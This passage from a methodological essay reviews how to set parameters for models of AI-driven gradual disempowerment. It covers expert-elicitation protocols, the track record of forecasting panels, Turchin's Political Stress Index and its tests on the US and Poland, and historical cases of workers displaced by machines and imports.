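6. The facilitator fits a distribution to the agreed judgements, and the group checks what it implies.

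The outline of an HSTalks lecture lists the roulette method, in which experts spread counters over a row of intervals, as an alternative for step 2. A version that NICE DSU, which advises on health-technology assessment in England, adapted for predicting patients' survival also requires a full report of how the organisers recruited the experts and what each one said.

The imaginary observer in step 5 lets experts agree on a distribution without giving up their own opinions. If one expert's median is 2 points and another's is 7, an observer who found both arguments persuasive would choose a wide distribution covering both. But a senior or confident expert can still sway the group, and the procedure doesn't measure how accurate the experts are.

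### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's method measures the experts' accuracy directly and does not require them to agree. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) describes its main components.

1. The analyst writes about ten seed questions from the experts' own field, whose true answers the analyst knows or will learn later.
2. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question and every question of interest.
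3. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score, which measures how well the true answers fit those percentiles.
4. The analyst gives each expert an information score, which rises as the expert's distributions become more concentrated.
5. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. An expert whose calibration is below a cutoff may get no weight.
6. The weighted average of the experts' distributions is the result.

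If an expert's percentiles are right, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into the four intervals they create. The analyst compares these expected shares, p, with the observed shares, s, by computing 2N Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least as large as the result. *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, which applies the method to an invasive fish, describes the score as the p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities are accurate.

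The table shows three invented experts, who each answered ten seed questions. The last column gives their answers to the question of interest, the probability that a exceeds 0.5.

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight | Chance that a exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 85% | 20% |
| B | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 0.064 | 1.5 | 15% | 40% |
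| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2.5 | Under 1% | 90% |

The weighted average is 23%, compared with 50% if all three experts are weighted equally. Expert C gives the narrowest ranges but is badly overconfident, since they contained only four of the ten true answers when they should have contained nine.

With only ten questions, two answers can change the result. If two of the three answers that fell above B's ranges had fallen just inside them, B's calibration score would have been 0.71, B's weight 66%, and the pooled chance 33%.

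### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) combines private estimates with discussion, as the Sheffield framework does, but the analyst pools the final answers mathematically. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* gives the order of the steps.

1. The organisers recruit a diverse group.
2. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private, anonymous estimate.
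3. The analyst combines the estimates and shows the experts how they compare.
4. A facilitator leads a discussion.
5. Each expert gives a second anonymous estimate, and the analyst combines these.

Each question has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies in that range. Asking for the extremes first keeps the expert from anchoring on a best guess. The analyst then rescales every range to the same confidence level. For example, a range of 2 to 6 points with a best guess of 4 and 70% confidence becomes about 1.4 to 6.6 at 90%.

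Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups and asked them to predict 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Pooled group judgements almost always outperformed individual ones, and discussion improved both. The groups worked remotely, which keeps costs down. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* suggests that conservation scientists seldom use structured protocols because of financial and practical constraints.

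### Whether weighting beats equal weights

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Weighted pooling scored better than equal weighting in 32 of them, but on the same seed questions used to set the weights. For a fairer test, they set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the pooled distributions on the rest. Weighted pooling then scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, weighted pooling would do this well less than once in a thousand times.

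The weighted pool's advantage came from its narrower distributions. On the held-out questions, its calibration score was about three quarters of the equal-weight pool's, but its information score was about double. Someone who worries most about overconfidence could therefore reasonably prefer equal weights.

The size of the advantage from weighting experts by performance has been disputed since 2008, when Robert Clemen tested 14 earlier studies on questions left out of the weighting and found no significant gain. Cooke objected that leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting, because the experts who did worst on the missing question gain weight just when their combined judgement is tested on it. Larger test sets reduce this bias but leave fewer questions for telling good experts from bad ones.

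Analysts also disagree about how to average experts' distributions. Suppose one expert estimates a at 0.3 and another at 0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging their probabilities gives two peaks and a 90% range of about 0.24 to 0.76. Averaging their percentiles gives a single peak at 0.5 and a 90% range of 0.42 to 0.58, which both experts consider very unlikely. A model of gradual disempowerment should probably average the probabilities, because a society at 0.3 and one at 0.7 could have quite different futures.

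### Dependent experts and dependent parameters

Experts who have read the same books are likely to share errors, which makes averaging their judgements less useful. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging ten experts is only as good as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and adding more experts can never do better than two independent ones. Kevin Wilson and Malcolm Farrow studied dependence in the older classical-model studies and found that very few experts had strongly correlated errors between questions. But those experts answered questions about established fields, whereas specialists in AI's effect on society share a much smaller literature.

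Parameters can also depend on each other. Suppose the experts give b the same beta distribution as a. The chance that feedback at least doubles the shock is 1.6% if the two are independent, but 7.8% if societies with a strong link in one direction have an equally strong link in the other. Asking about a and b separately would not reveal which case applies, so the analyst should also ask how learning one would change the experts' view of the other.

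### Prior predictive checks

In a prior predictive check, the analyst tests a prior by drawing parameter values from it, running the simulator with each set, and asking the experts whether the simulated outcomes are plausible.

In the two-coupling example with flat priors, a shock of 10 points leads to an economic loss of more than 50 points in 2% of draws and more than 100 in 0.5%. If the index runs from 0 to 100, a loss of more than 100 points is impossible. The experts might respond by lowering the probability of strong couplings, or they might decide that the equations need a limit on losses.

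The check is especially useful with six links, because six estimates that each look reasonable can together imply absurd losses. The analyst should not show the experts the data that will later be used to calibrate the model, because those data would count twice, as they did in the Covasim calibration.

### What recent panels say about AI's social effects

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used it to ask 272 experts about 24 risks. The panel put the chance that AI-related centralisation of power causes a catastrophe by 2030 above 10%, even with practical safeguards. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or an authoritarian lock-in, and the researchers acknowledge that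 these may not be equally severe. They describe the results as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies, and a modeller could not turn such an answer into a coupling strength.

Conditional questions come closer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that condition, the median expert expected little change. But the panellists who predicted the most authoritarian states pointed to surveillance, censorship and repression, which act on politics directly rather than through the economy. Using this forecast to set *a* would therefore overstate the economic link.

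Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters about three levels of AI progress. If progress was rapid, the experts expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, about half of it because of AI. They disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Their uncertainty was mostly about how society would respond, which is also the main uncertainty about coupling strengths.

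*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in its panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A prior built only from the spread of experts' best guesses would leave out each expert's own uncertainty and so be too narrow.

### How the panels have scored

In late 2025, the median expert on that panel predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A system reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. One reader noted that the benchmark had only 15 problems, so 33% was five correct answers.

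In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI systems to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, a system had reached 3.1 hours.

An earlier tournament, in 2022, gave more varied results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of its questions:

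- On four AI benchmarks, domain experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasting, had given them 9.7%.
- Both groups had expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.
- The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat simply extending the current trend.

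So the panels have not been too cautious about everything. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one forecaster reported having been somewhat too optimistic about AI benchmarks in 2025 and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. These results do not show whether experts underestimate AI's effects on politics or culture, so there is no sound basis for scaling up their answers to correct for past errors.

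### Seed questions for change without precedent

Cooke's method needs seed questions from the experts' own field, but gradual disempowerment has no earlier case to supply them. Possible substitutes include:

- **Published indicators.** The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has predicted the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report for 2026 and 2028.
- **Political events.** Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) includes expert forecasts of six events and tracks which questions have been resolved.
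- **Past episodes.** Estimates of how many workers an earlier technology displaced could serve, provided the experts do not already know them.

The seed questions should cover different subjects, because Cooke's calibration score treats each miss as an independent mistake. AI capabilities, for example, tend to advance together, so Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that the recent misses in forecasting them are one large failure.

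It is also unclear whether accuracy on such questions carries over to long-run social change. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. Weighting forecasters by short-run accuracy would therefore have changed the long-run estimates very little.

### Whether to use elicited priors there

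The best argument for elicited priors is that the modeller has to use some prior, and even a flat one is a judgement, made by one person who may not realise it. Experts give reasons that others can challenge, and they can correct the model's structure as well as its numbers, for instance by objecting that b could be negative.

The main objection is that no data will correct the experts if they are wrong. If researchers know only that ab = 0.2, the posterior chance that a exceeds 0.5 is 43% with flat priors and 24% with the beta prior on a. The difference comes entirely from the expert's answer, but a reader may think the 24% came from the data. The choice of panel adds to the problem, since people who think gradual disempowerment is likely are probably more inclined to study it.

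Experts' errors can do less harm if they supply only the ranges and signs of parameters, which are all that history matching needs for its starting region. If a decision requires probabilities, the analyst can run the model separately with each expert's prior and report the results next to the pooled one. If every expert's prior leads to the same decision, their disagreement does not affect it. Otherwise, the decision-makers should know which expert's view the decision depends on.

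## Structural-demographic models fitted to records of unrest

Structural-demographic theory explains revolutions and civil wars by slow changes in wages, elite numbers and state finances. Its supporters have compared it with historical records, so it has more than expert opinion behind it. It also describes how the economy affects politics, one of the links that a model of gradual disempowerment needs.

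The sociologist Jack Goldstone set out the theory in 1991 and compared revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds slowly and can be measured, but the trigger, such as a Tunisian fruit vendor setting himself on fire before the Arab Spring, is hard or impossible to predict. The theory therefore forecasts the decades in which unrest is likely, not the date it will begin.

### The Political Stress Index

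Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, adapted Goldstone's measure of this pressure, the Political Stress Index Ψ:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

| Component | Formula | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) | (1/w) × U × A | w: workers' wage divided by GDP per person; U: share of people living in cities; A: share aged 20 to 29 |
| Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) | e / (sε) | e: elites as a share of the population; ε: average elite income divided by GDP per person; s: government employees per person |
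| State fiscal distress (SFD) | (Y/G) × D | Y/G: government debt divided by GDP; D: share of people who distrust state institutions |

Cities make collective action easier, and people in their twenties are more open to radical ideas. Elite mobilization potential (EMP) rises with elite overproduction, when more wealthy or educated people seek high positions than are available.

The index is the product of its components, so doubling any one doubles the index. Turchin uses only relative changes over time, so he can drop constants, including s if it is roughly constant. He also leaves out any effect of unrest on the other variables and calls such models "dynamically incomplete". They can describe how pressure builds but not how a wave of violence eventually reduces it.

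### Why the elite share enters squared

Few countries have long records of elite numbers, so the model calculates the elite share from wages:

de/dt = μ0 (w0 − w) / w

When the relative wage w is below w0, employers and investors keep more of what workers produce, and more people rise into the elite than fall out of it. The parameter μ0 sets how fast this happens.

The model also assumes that elites divide whatever part of GDP does not go to workers. If λ is the share of the population that works, average elite income is

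ε = (1 − λw) / e

With s constant, elite mobilisation potential is therefore proportional to

e / ε = e² / (1 − λw)

Doubling the elite share quadruples this term. Turchin includes e twice because a larger elite means more competition for government posts and a smaller income for each member. But squaring the elite share also amplifies percentage errors in its modelled value, which then carry into the index.

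If w0 is 1 and the relative wage stays at 0.8 for ten years, the elite share grows by a quarter of μ0 each year. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025) point out in *Political Stress Index of Poland* that both values of μ0 in the table, 0.1 and 0.002, appear in Turchin's paper with little explanation.

| μ0 | Elite share at the start | Elite share after ten years | Elite term multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
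| 0.1 | 10% | 35% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 26% | 676 |
| 0.002 | 10% | 10.5% | 1.1 |
| 0.002 | 1% | 1.5% | 2.3 |

The same ten years of low wages can therefore mean either almost no change in political stress or an enormous rise.

### The United States and the 2010 forecast

*The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) describes the American version of the model. Wages, urbanisation, age structure and debt come from published statistics. Distrust is the share of people who tell the Pew Research Center that they trust the government in Washington only some of the time or never. The index starts in 1958, when Pew first asked the question. The elite share and elite incomes come from the equations above, with μ0, w0 and λ estimated from the data.

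In *Nature* in 2010, Turchin wrote that the next decade was "likely to be a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. The sentence gives no number of events, and the detailed equations appeared three years later.

Turchin and Korotayev tested the forecast against data through 2018 from the Cross-National Time-Series archive. The archive counts anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots of more than 100. For American riots between 1920 and 2010, they compared the archive with a separate database of political violence and found similar broad trends. They left out purges, revolutions and major government crises, which are too rare in Western democracies to show a trend.

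In the United States, demonstrations and riots peaked in the late 1960s, stayed low until 2010 and then rose about tenfold. Britain had its earlier peak in the early 1980s and a similar rise after 2010. Turchin and Korotayev conclude that the models accurately predicted what happened in both countries. However, the British model dates from 2017, when much of that rise had already happened.

The kind of unrest in the United States also changed. Riots dominated in the 1960s, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots. Because the theory concerns revolution and civil war, a decade of mostly peaceful protest supports it less than the tenfold figure suggests.

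### What a chance forecaster would have got

Turchin and Korotayev did not compare the forecast with a baseline. A coin toss between more unrest and less would have had a 50% chance of being right.

Unrest was unusually low in 2010, so a forecaster who knew the record could have done better without any theory. In *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, Jochim and Bornholdt (2026) found a correlation of 0.65 between the numbers of lethal American riots in consecutive five-year periods, which implies a correlation of about 0.42 over two periods. If unrest was one standard deviation below its long-run average in the late 2000s, and its fluctuations are roughly normally distributed, the chance that it would be higher ten years later was about 74%. This figure is rough because riot counts are far from normally distributed and the archive used for scoring covers different events.

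If "likely" meant a probability of 80%, the Bayes factor for Turchin's forecast is 1.6 against the coin and only 1.1 against the persistence rule. A forecast of a tenfold rise would have deserved much more credit.

A forecast made by counting years from the last peak would also have succeeded. American violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and Turchin and Korotayev say that this 50-year cycle was due to peak again around 2020. They left the cycle out of their model and warn against forecasting by counting the years since the last outbreak. But we cannot tell from the outcome whether their forecast succeeded because of the structural pressures or because of the cycle.

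Rises in other countries add little evidence for the model. Demonstrations and riots also increased in France, Italy and Spain, for which nobody had built a full model. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that the modern world is too interconnected for their cases to be independent, and that the index omits influences from abroad, such as food prices or a revolution in a similar country. One international wave of protest could account for all five rises.

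In the forecast's favour, Turchin predicted that unrest would rise when many informed people did not. Unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and prominent writers such as Steven Pinker were arguing that violence was in long-term decline.

The theory's supporters also cite about twenty past crises that fit it, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. Turchin and Korotayev admit that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he had used the same data to build the theory, but say that most later tests used new data. But a list of crises cannot show how often the same pressures built up without a crisis.

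### The test on Poland

When Stachowiak and Pasek applied the model to Poland, they could measure every input for the years since about 1990, including the size of the elite. They counted managers, senior officials, doctors, lawyers, professors and financial experts, plus a tenth of the people in groups such as engineers, IT specialists, journalists and artists. Their numbers agreed closely with those of a Polish sociologist who had used a different method.

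The modelled elite share was very different from the measured one. With μ0 = 0.1, w0 = 1 and an elite share of 10% in 1990, the modelled share falls to 2% by 2020. Running the model backwards from 10% in 2020 gives about 22% in 1998. If the model is set to match the measured share in 1998, the elite share is negative by 2020.

Neither version of the index shows a revolt coming. The version with measured elites even falls slightly after 2010, while the conflict between the nationalist right and the liberal left was growing and large protests followed new restrictions on abortion. Stachowiak and Pasek suggest two reasons:

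- The index contains wages, debt and trust, but nothing about conflicts over values.
- Young Poles can leave. After Poland joined the European Union in 2004, the share of emigrants who were in their twenties rose from 20% to over 40%.

They also consider the low index consistent with the peaceful change of government in the October 2023 election. Whether the index failed depends on what it is supposed to predict. No revolution occurred, but the abortion protests were anti-government demonstrations, which Turchin and Korotayev counted as instability when they scored the American forecast.

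The second application covers 1950 onwards. Stachowiak and Pasek dropped distrust, because opinion polls from the communist period are unreliable or missing, and calculated the elite share from the equations. The index rose steeply in the 1970s and 1980s and peaked as the communist regime collapsed, an agreement they call remarkable.

The agreement is less impressive because it depended on an almost 200-fold rise in the elite term, which the model produced by making 93% of Poles members of the elite in the 1990s. Debt rose tenfold and mass mobilisation potential hardly changed. Stachowiak and Pasek also point out that workers in state-owned industry earned much the same everywhere and could not start businesses, so the route into the elite that the model assumes was largely closed.

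The index also closely follows the debt series, so Poland's debt alone would have given much the same warning. The fit to 1989 is therefore weak evidence for the elite mechanism, which failed when Stachowiak and Pasek checked it against occupational statistics.

### The proposed repairs

The elite equation does not keep the elite share between 0 and 100%. The share can rise steadily even when wages average exactly w0, because the equation divides by the wage and so gives more weight to low-wage years. If the relative wage swings smoothly between 0.67 and 1.33, with w0 = 1 and μ0 = 0.1, the elite share rises by about 30 percentage points in fifty years.

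Stachowiak and Pasek propose a logistic version:

de/dt = e(1 − e) μ0 (w0 − w) / w

The extra factor keeps the elite share between 0 and 100% by slowing its change near either limit. In the ten-year example with μ0 = 0.1, the share would rise from 10% to 12.5% instead of 35%. A long period of low wages would still move it towards 100%. The model was not refitted to the Polish history with this equation, so nobody knows whether it would still agree with 1989.

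Their preferred repair is to reinterpret e as the resentment that people accumulate when their pay lags behind GDP per person, since the equation adds up past shortfalls in wages. This would explain why the index could rise in a country where few people were joining the elite.

It would also make the model harder to test, because no one has a record of resentment in communist Poland comparable to the occupational statistics that contradicted the modelled elite. In the formula for elite income, e is the number of people who share the surplus, so the squared term would need a new justification.

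### The methodological guide and the study of Japan

The closest thing to a reply to the Polish study was published before it. In *Empirically Testing and Refining Structural Demographic Theory*, Turchin and Hoyer (2023) write that the theory is "likely to fail in many ways" and urge other researchers to apply it to as many societies as possible. They want to learn how accurately it forecasts unrest, how much each driver contributes compared with those in rival theories, and where intervention might help. On this view, the Polish result is a reason to improve the model rather than abandon it. That is reasonable as long as researchers finalize each improved version before testing it.

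The study of Japan is a better test than the 2010 forecast. Orlandi and Turchin (2025), in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*, calculate the index from the 1990s onwards, project it to 2050 under several scenarios and plan to check the projections after ten years. One of several scenarios may match events by luck, so a fair score would use only the scenario whose policies Japan adopted.

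Turchin argued in 2013 that average wages are misleading because they include the pay of chief executives, and he used the pay of production workers for the United States. *The Structural-Demographic State of Japan III* (Turchin, 2026) measures the relative wage as the median wage divided by GDP per person. Stachowiak and Pasek used average wages for Poland. Because w0 is a point on the wage scale, a value that suits American production workers may not suit Polish averages, which could explain part of the Polish failure.

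*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines societies that came under the same pressures but avoided the worst through reform, including early Republican Rome and nineteenth-century England. If high stress can end in either revolt or reform, a peaceful decade after a high reading does not count clearly against the theory unless the theory also predicts which societies will reform.

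In *Using AI to model future societal instability*, Zeng, Blank and Schroeder make a different forecast by extrapolating working-age populations and state budgets in the United States, Sweden, India and China. They expect governments to struggle to pay for growing social spending, whereas Turchin predicts a political crisis. China faces the greatest strain because its working-age share falls by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050. Both forecasts include tension in the United States, so more American protest would not show which is right.

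### Comparing only the shape of unrest

Jochim and Bornholdt do not fit their model, which has 2,500 agents on a grid, each with one opinion. An agent picks a random neighbour and adopts that neighbour's opinion with a probability equal to the share of all agents who hold it, but never returns to an opinion it has held before. In every round, one agent receives a completely new opinion. The model alternates between long periods under one dominant opinion and rapid takeovers by another, without any tuning.

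They compare two features with records of violence, which makes this a small case of pattern-oriented modelling.

Violent events clustered in time in both China and the United States. The number in one five-year period correlated with the number in the next at about 0.65, far above the chance level estimated by shuffling the periods 10,000 times. In eleven European series the correlation was 0.32 or less, and it mostly disappeared once slow changes over a century were removed.

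In the model, opinion changes rise exponentially to a peak and then fall in a roughly straight line. When the peaks in each record were aligned and averaged, an exponential curve fitted the rise well for both China and the United States. A straight line fitted the decline in China as well as an exponential did, but in the United States the exponential fitted better, explaining 90% of the variation against 74% for the line.

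Persistence alone could produce much of this. Suppose the only pattern in the five-year counts is a correlation of 0.65 between neighbouring periods. On average, the excess above the normal level is then 65% of its peak value one period before or after the peak, 42% two periods away and 27% three periods away. This is an exponential rise and fall, so only the straight decline in China favours the opinion model.

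The model has no parameters to adjust, so its fit cannot come from tuning. But Jochim and Bornholdt do not match its rounds to years, so it cannot predict when the next peak will come.

### Recovering parameters from a model's own output

Sendera's master's thesis, *Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model* (2019), calibrates a model against data that the model itself produced. HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics) simulates commoners, elites, natural resources and accumulated wealth.

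Sendera chose the parameter values, ran the model and treated years 150 to 300 as observations, then used approximate Bayesian computation to try to recover the parameters and reproduce the 150 years before and after. Each prior covered only 10% either side of the true value. With 16 observation times and the strictest fit, the average error was 2.5 for the later years, when the model oscillates regularly, and 24 for the more turbulent earlier years.

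This tests the method but not the theory, because the data contain nothing about any real society. The test was also easy, since the model was correct and the priors were close to the answer, yet about one calibration in ten still became stuck far from the best fit. Modellers of real societies start with much less knowledge, as the 50-fold gap between Turchin's two values of μ0 shows.

A similar exercise with wide priors and a simulated record as long as the American one would show which parameters calibration can recover in the Political Stress Index.

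### Which parameters the records constrain

Part of the answer follows from the equations. Write e0 for the elite share at the start and I for the sum of (w0 − w)/w over the years since then. The original equation gives e = e0 + μ0 I, so the elite share has grown by a factor of

1 + (μ0/e0) × I

The index uses only relative changes, so a record of relative stress can identify the ratio μ0/e0 but not μ0 or e0 separately. The two-coupling example had the same problem, because measurements of E identified only the product ab. Under the logistic equation, relative growth depends on μ0 and hardly at all on e0 as long as elites are few, so the repair also changes which parameters the data can constrain.

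| Quantity | What the records can establish |
|---|---|
| λ, urban share, youth share, debt | Official statistics measure them directly |
| μ0 and e0 | Only their ratio, unless someone counts the elite |
| w0 | Separate from μ0 only if wages change a good deal |
| Weights of the three components | Equal by assumption, with too few waves of unrest to estimate them |
| Number of riots at a given level of stress | Nothing yet, because the model has no equation for it |

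When the relative wage is steady, μ0 and w0 are hard to estimate separately. At a wage of 0.8, for example, μ0 = 0.1 with w0 = 1 gives the same elite growth as μ0 = 0.05 with w0 = 1.2. The weights are even harder to estimate, because falling wages raise both mass and elite mobilisation potential, so the two tend to move together, and the American index since 1958 covers only two waves of unrest.

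If a model has no equation for riots, it gives history matching no predicted output to test, and researchers can only judge whether the model's curve and the curve of recorded unrest rise at about the same time.

These gaps would be serious in a model of AI's effects. If AI reduced the relative wage to 0.1, the original equation with w0 = 1 would add 90 percentage points a year to the elite share if μ0 were 0.1, and 1.8 points if μ0 were 0.002. The first figure is absurd, and no record of unrest used to fit the model comes from a society with wages that low.

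Better records of elites would help more than longer records of riots. *Age of Discord II*, a research page on American history, describes three proxies for elite overproduction between 1780 and 2010: the largest fortunes and the cost of elite education, both relative to median income, and polarisation in Congress. Modellers could use these to test whether the modelled elite share rises and falls at the right times. The proxies cannot show the level of that share, so separating μ0 from e0 would still require a count of elites like the one Stachowiak and Pasek made for Poland.

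## Displacement of workers in the past as numerical targets

Structural-demographic models take wages from published statistics, but a model of AI's effects has to calculate how far wages and employment fall when machines take over people's work. Modellers can check that calculation against earlier cases in which machines or imports replaced workers. Each case used as a target needs a measured quantity with a central value and an error band, and a simulator output to compare it with. The political effects of those losses have separate targets.

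### British workers, 1780 to 1840

Output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12%, according to figures from the economic historian Robert Allen cited in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019). Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) also reports that the profit rate doubled and that profits took a growing share of national income.

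Wages fell by 23% relative to output per worker (1.12/1.46 = 0.77). Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%, but the ratio of wages to output per worker was still 10% below its 1780 level. At that pace, half of the gap closes in about fifty years.

Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy, but argues that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because labour's share depends on wages relative to the price of what workers produce, such as cloth, rather than what they buy, such as bread. If wages kept pace with output at producers' prices but bought only 12% more consumer goods, those goods must have become about 30% more expensive relative to everything Britain produced.

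The dispute matters for gradual disempowerment because bread can become more expensive without workers becoming less important to their employers. Allen and Crafts agree that wages in consumer prices lagged, so a simulator can safely use those wages as a target. For labour's share, the modeller should try a fall of 23% and a fall of zero separately, because the midpoint of about 12% would match neither account.

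These national averages barely reflect what happened to the handloom weavers, the best-known victims of the period, who lost their trade to power looms. If a trade employs 5% of workers and its wages halve, the average wage falls by only 2.5%. A simulator that follows separate occupations would need the weavers' own earnings as its target.

### Telephone operators, 1920 to 1940

Telephone operator was among the most common jobs for American women in the early 1900s. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of the national network. Because cities switched at different times, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares young women in cities that had switched with those in cities that had not.

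Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but the young women who came of working age afterwards were no less likely to have a job. Clerical and lower-skilled service work, including some new kinds of job, grew enough to absorb them. The women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work ten years later. Feigenbaum and Gross found this by using genealogical records to follow the same women from one census to the next.

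Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, also point out that many young women left work anyway as they grew older and married. Employers can shrink an occupation with such high turnover largely by not hiring, so the adjustment was probably easier than for workers who expect to keep a job for forty years. The case is most useful as two weak patterns: no fall in employment among newcomers, and a lasting loss for workers replaced by machines.

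### Industrial robots, 1990 to 2007

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work, by how exposed their industries were to robots. In the 2017 version, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. MIT Sloan gives the figures in the published 2020 version as 0.2 points and 0.42%, and puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs.

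MIT News gives the national loss as 3.3 workers per robot, which is the same estimate in other units. If about 60% of people are in work, a thousand workers correspond to roughly 1,670 people, and 0.2% of those is 3.3. The 2017 NBER version of *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* gives a larger loss, 5.6 workers per robot, within the area that received the robot.

The areas most exposed to robots after 1990 had followed the same trends as other areas before then, and exposure to robots was only weakly related to exposure to imports or offshoring. Both findings support a causal reading. But Acemoglu and Restrepo caution that net effects are hard to measure, and the result may not hold elsewhere. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found no overall loss of jobs from robots in Germany, because growth in services made up for the losses in manufacturing.

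### Imports from China, 2000 to 2019

Trade can displace workers much as machines do. In 2000 the United States made its low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, and in 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization. The Cato Institute's *China Shock* dates the surge in imports to the following decade. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compares commuting zones that faced more and less competition from these imports.

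Imports stopped rising relative to the economy in about 2010, yet employment and income per person in the exposed areas were still depressed in 2019. Over the whole period, import competition lowered the share of people working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, or 55% of the actual fall. Total employment fell by 86 jobs for every hundred lost in manufacturing, a loss of about 1.3 percentage points. Economists had expected people to move to places with more work, but Bertrand (2021), in *Comments and Discussion*, notes that this broadly failed to happen and that the damage lasted longer in some areas than in others.

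The exposed factory towns and the telephone cities had about the same time to adjust, but the effects on overall employment were opposite. Operators were young, worked in every sizeable city and often left the job early, whereas a factory closure could remove a town's main employer. A simulator with a single recovery rate for all displaced workers would therefore miss one of the two targets. The recovery rate needs to depend on the workers' age and the other work available locally.

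### Why local losses do not add up to a national loss

Comparisons between areas measure how much worse the exposed areas did than the others, but they cannot show what happened to the country as a whole. In two invented cases that illustrate this, robots arrive in one of two towns.

| Case | Jobs in the town with robots | Jobs in the other town | Gap between the towns | National change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
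| Cheaper goods create work elsewhere | −4 | +2 | 6 | −2 |
| Suppliers elsewhere lose orders | −6 | −2 | 4 | −8 |

The case with the smaller gap has four times the national loss. In the regression change in employment = α + β × exposure, comparing areas gives an estimate of β. The intercept α includes everything that affects all areas equally, so it mixes the effects of lower prices and interest rate changes with those of the ordinary business cycle. Estimating the national effect requires another model to separate the part of α due to the robots from the rest.

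Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate, a loss of 3.3 workers per robot, comes from a model in which areas trade with one another. A simulator calibrated to that estimate would therefore partly reproduce the model's assumptions. It is better to simulate areas with different numbers of robots, compare them as Acemoglu and Restrepo did, and check whether the gap is close to their local estimate of 5.6 workers per robot. A simulator without separate areas cannot use the local estimate.

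Autor and colleagues faced the same difficulty in *The China shock* (2016). They wrote that employment had fallen nationally in the industries exposed to imports and that offsetting gains in other industries had "yet to materialize". This evidence covers the whole country, but the financial crisis also destroyed jobs during the same period.

### The first years of generative AI

The most detailed current figures come from payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if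 it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

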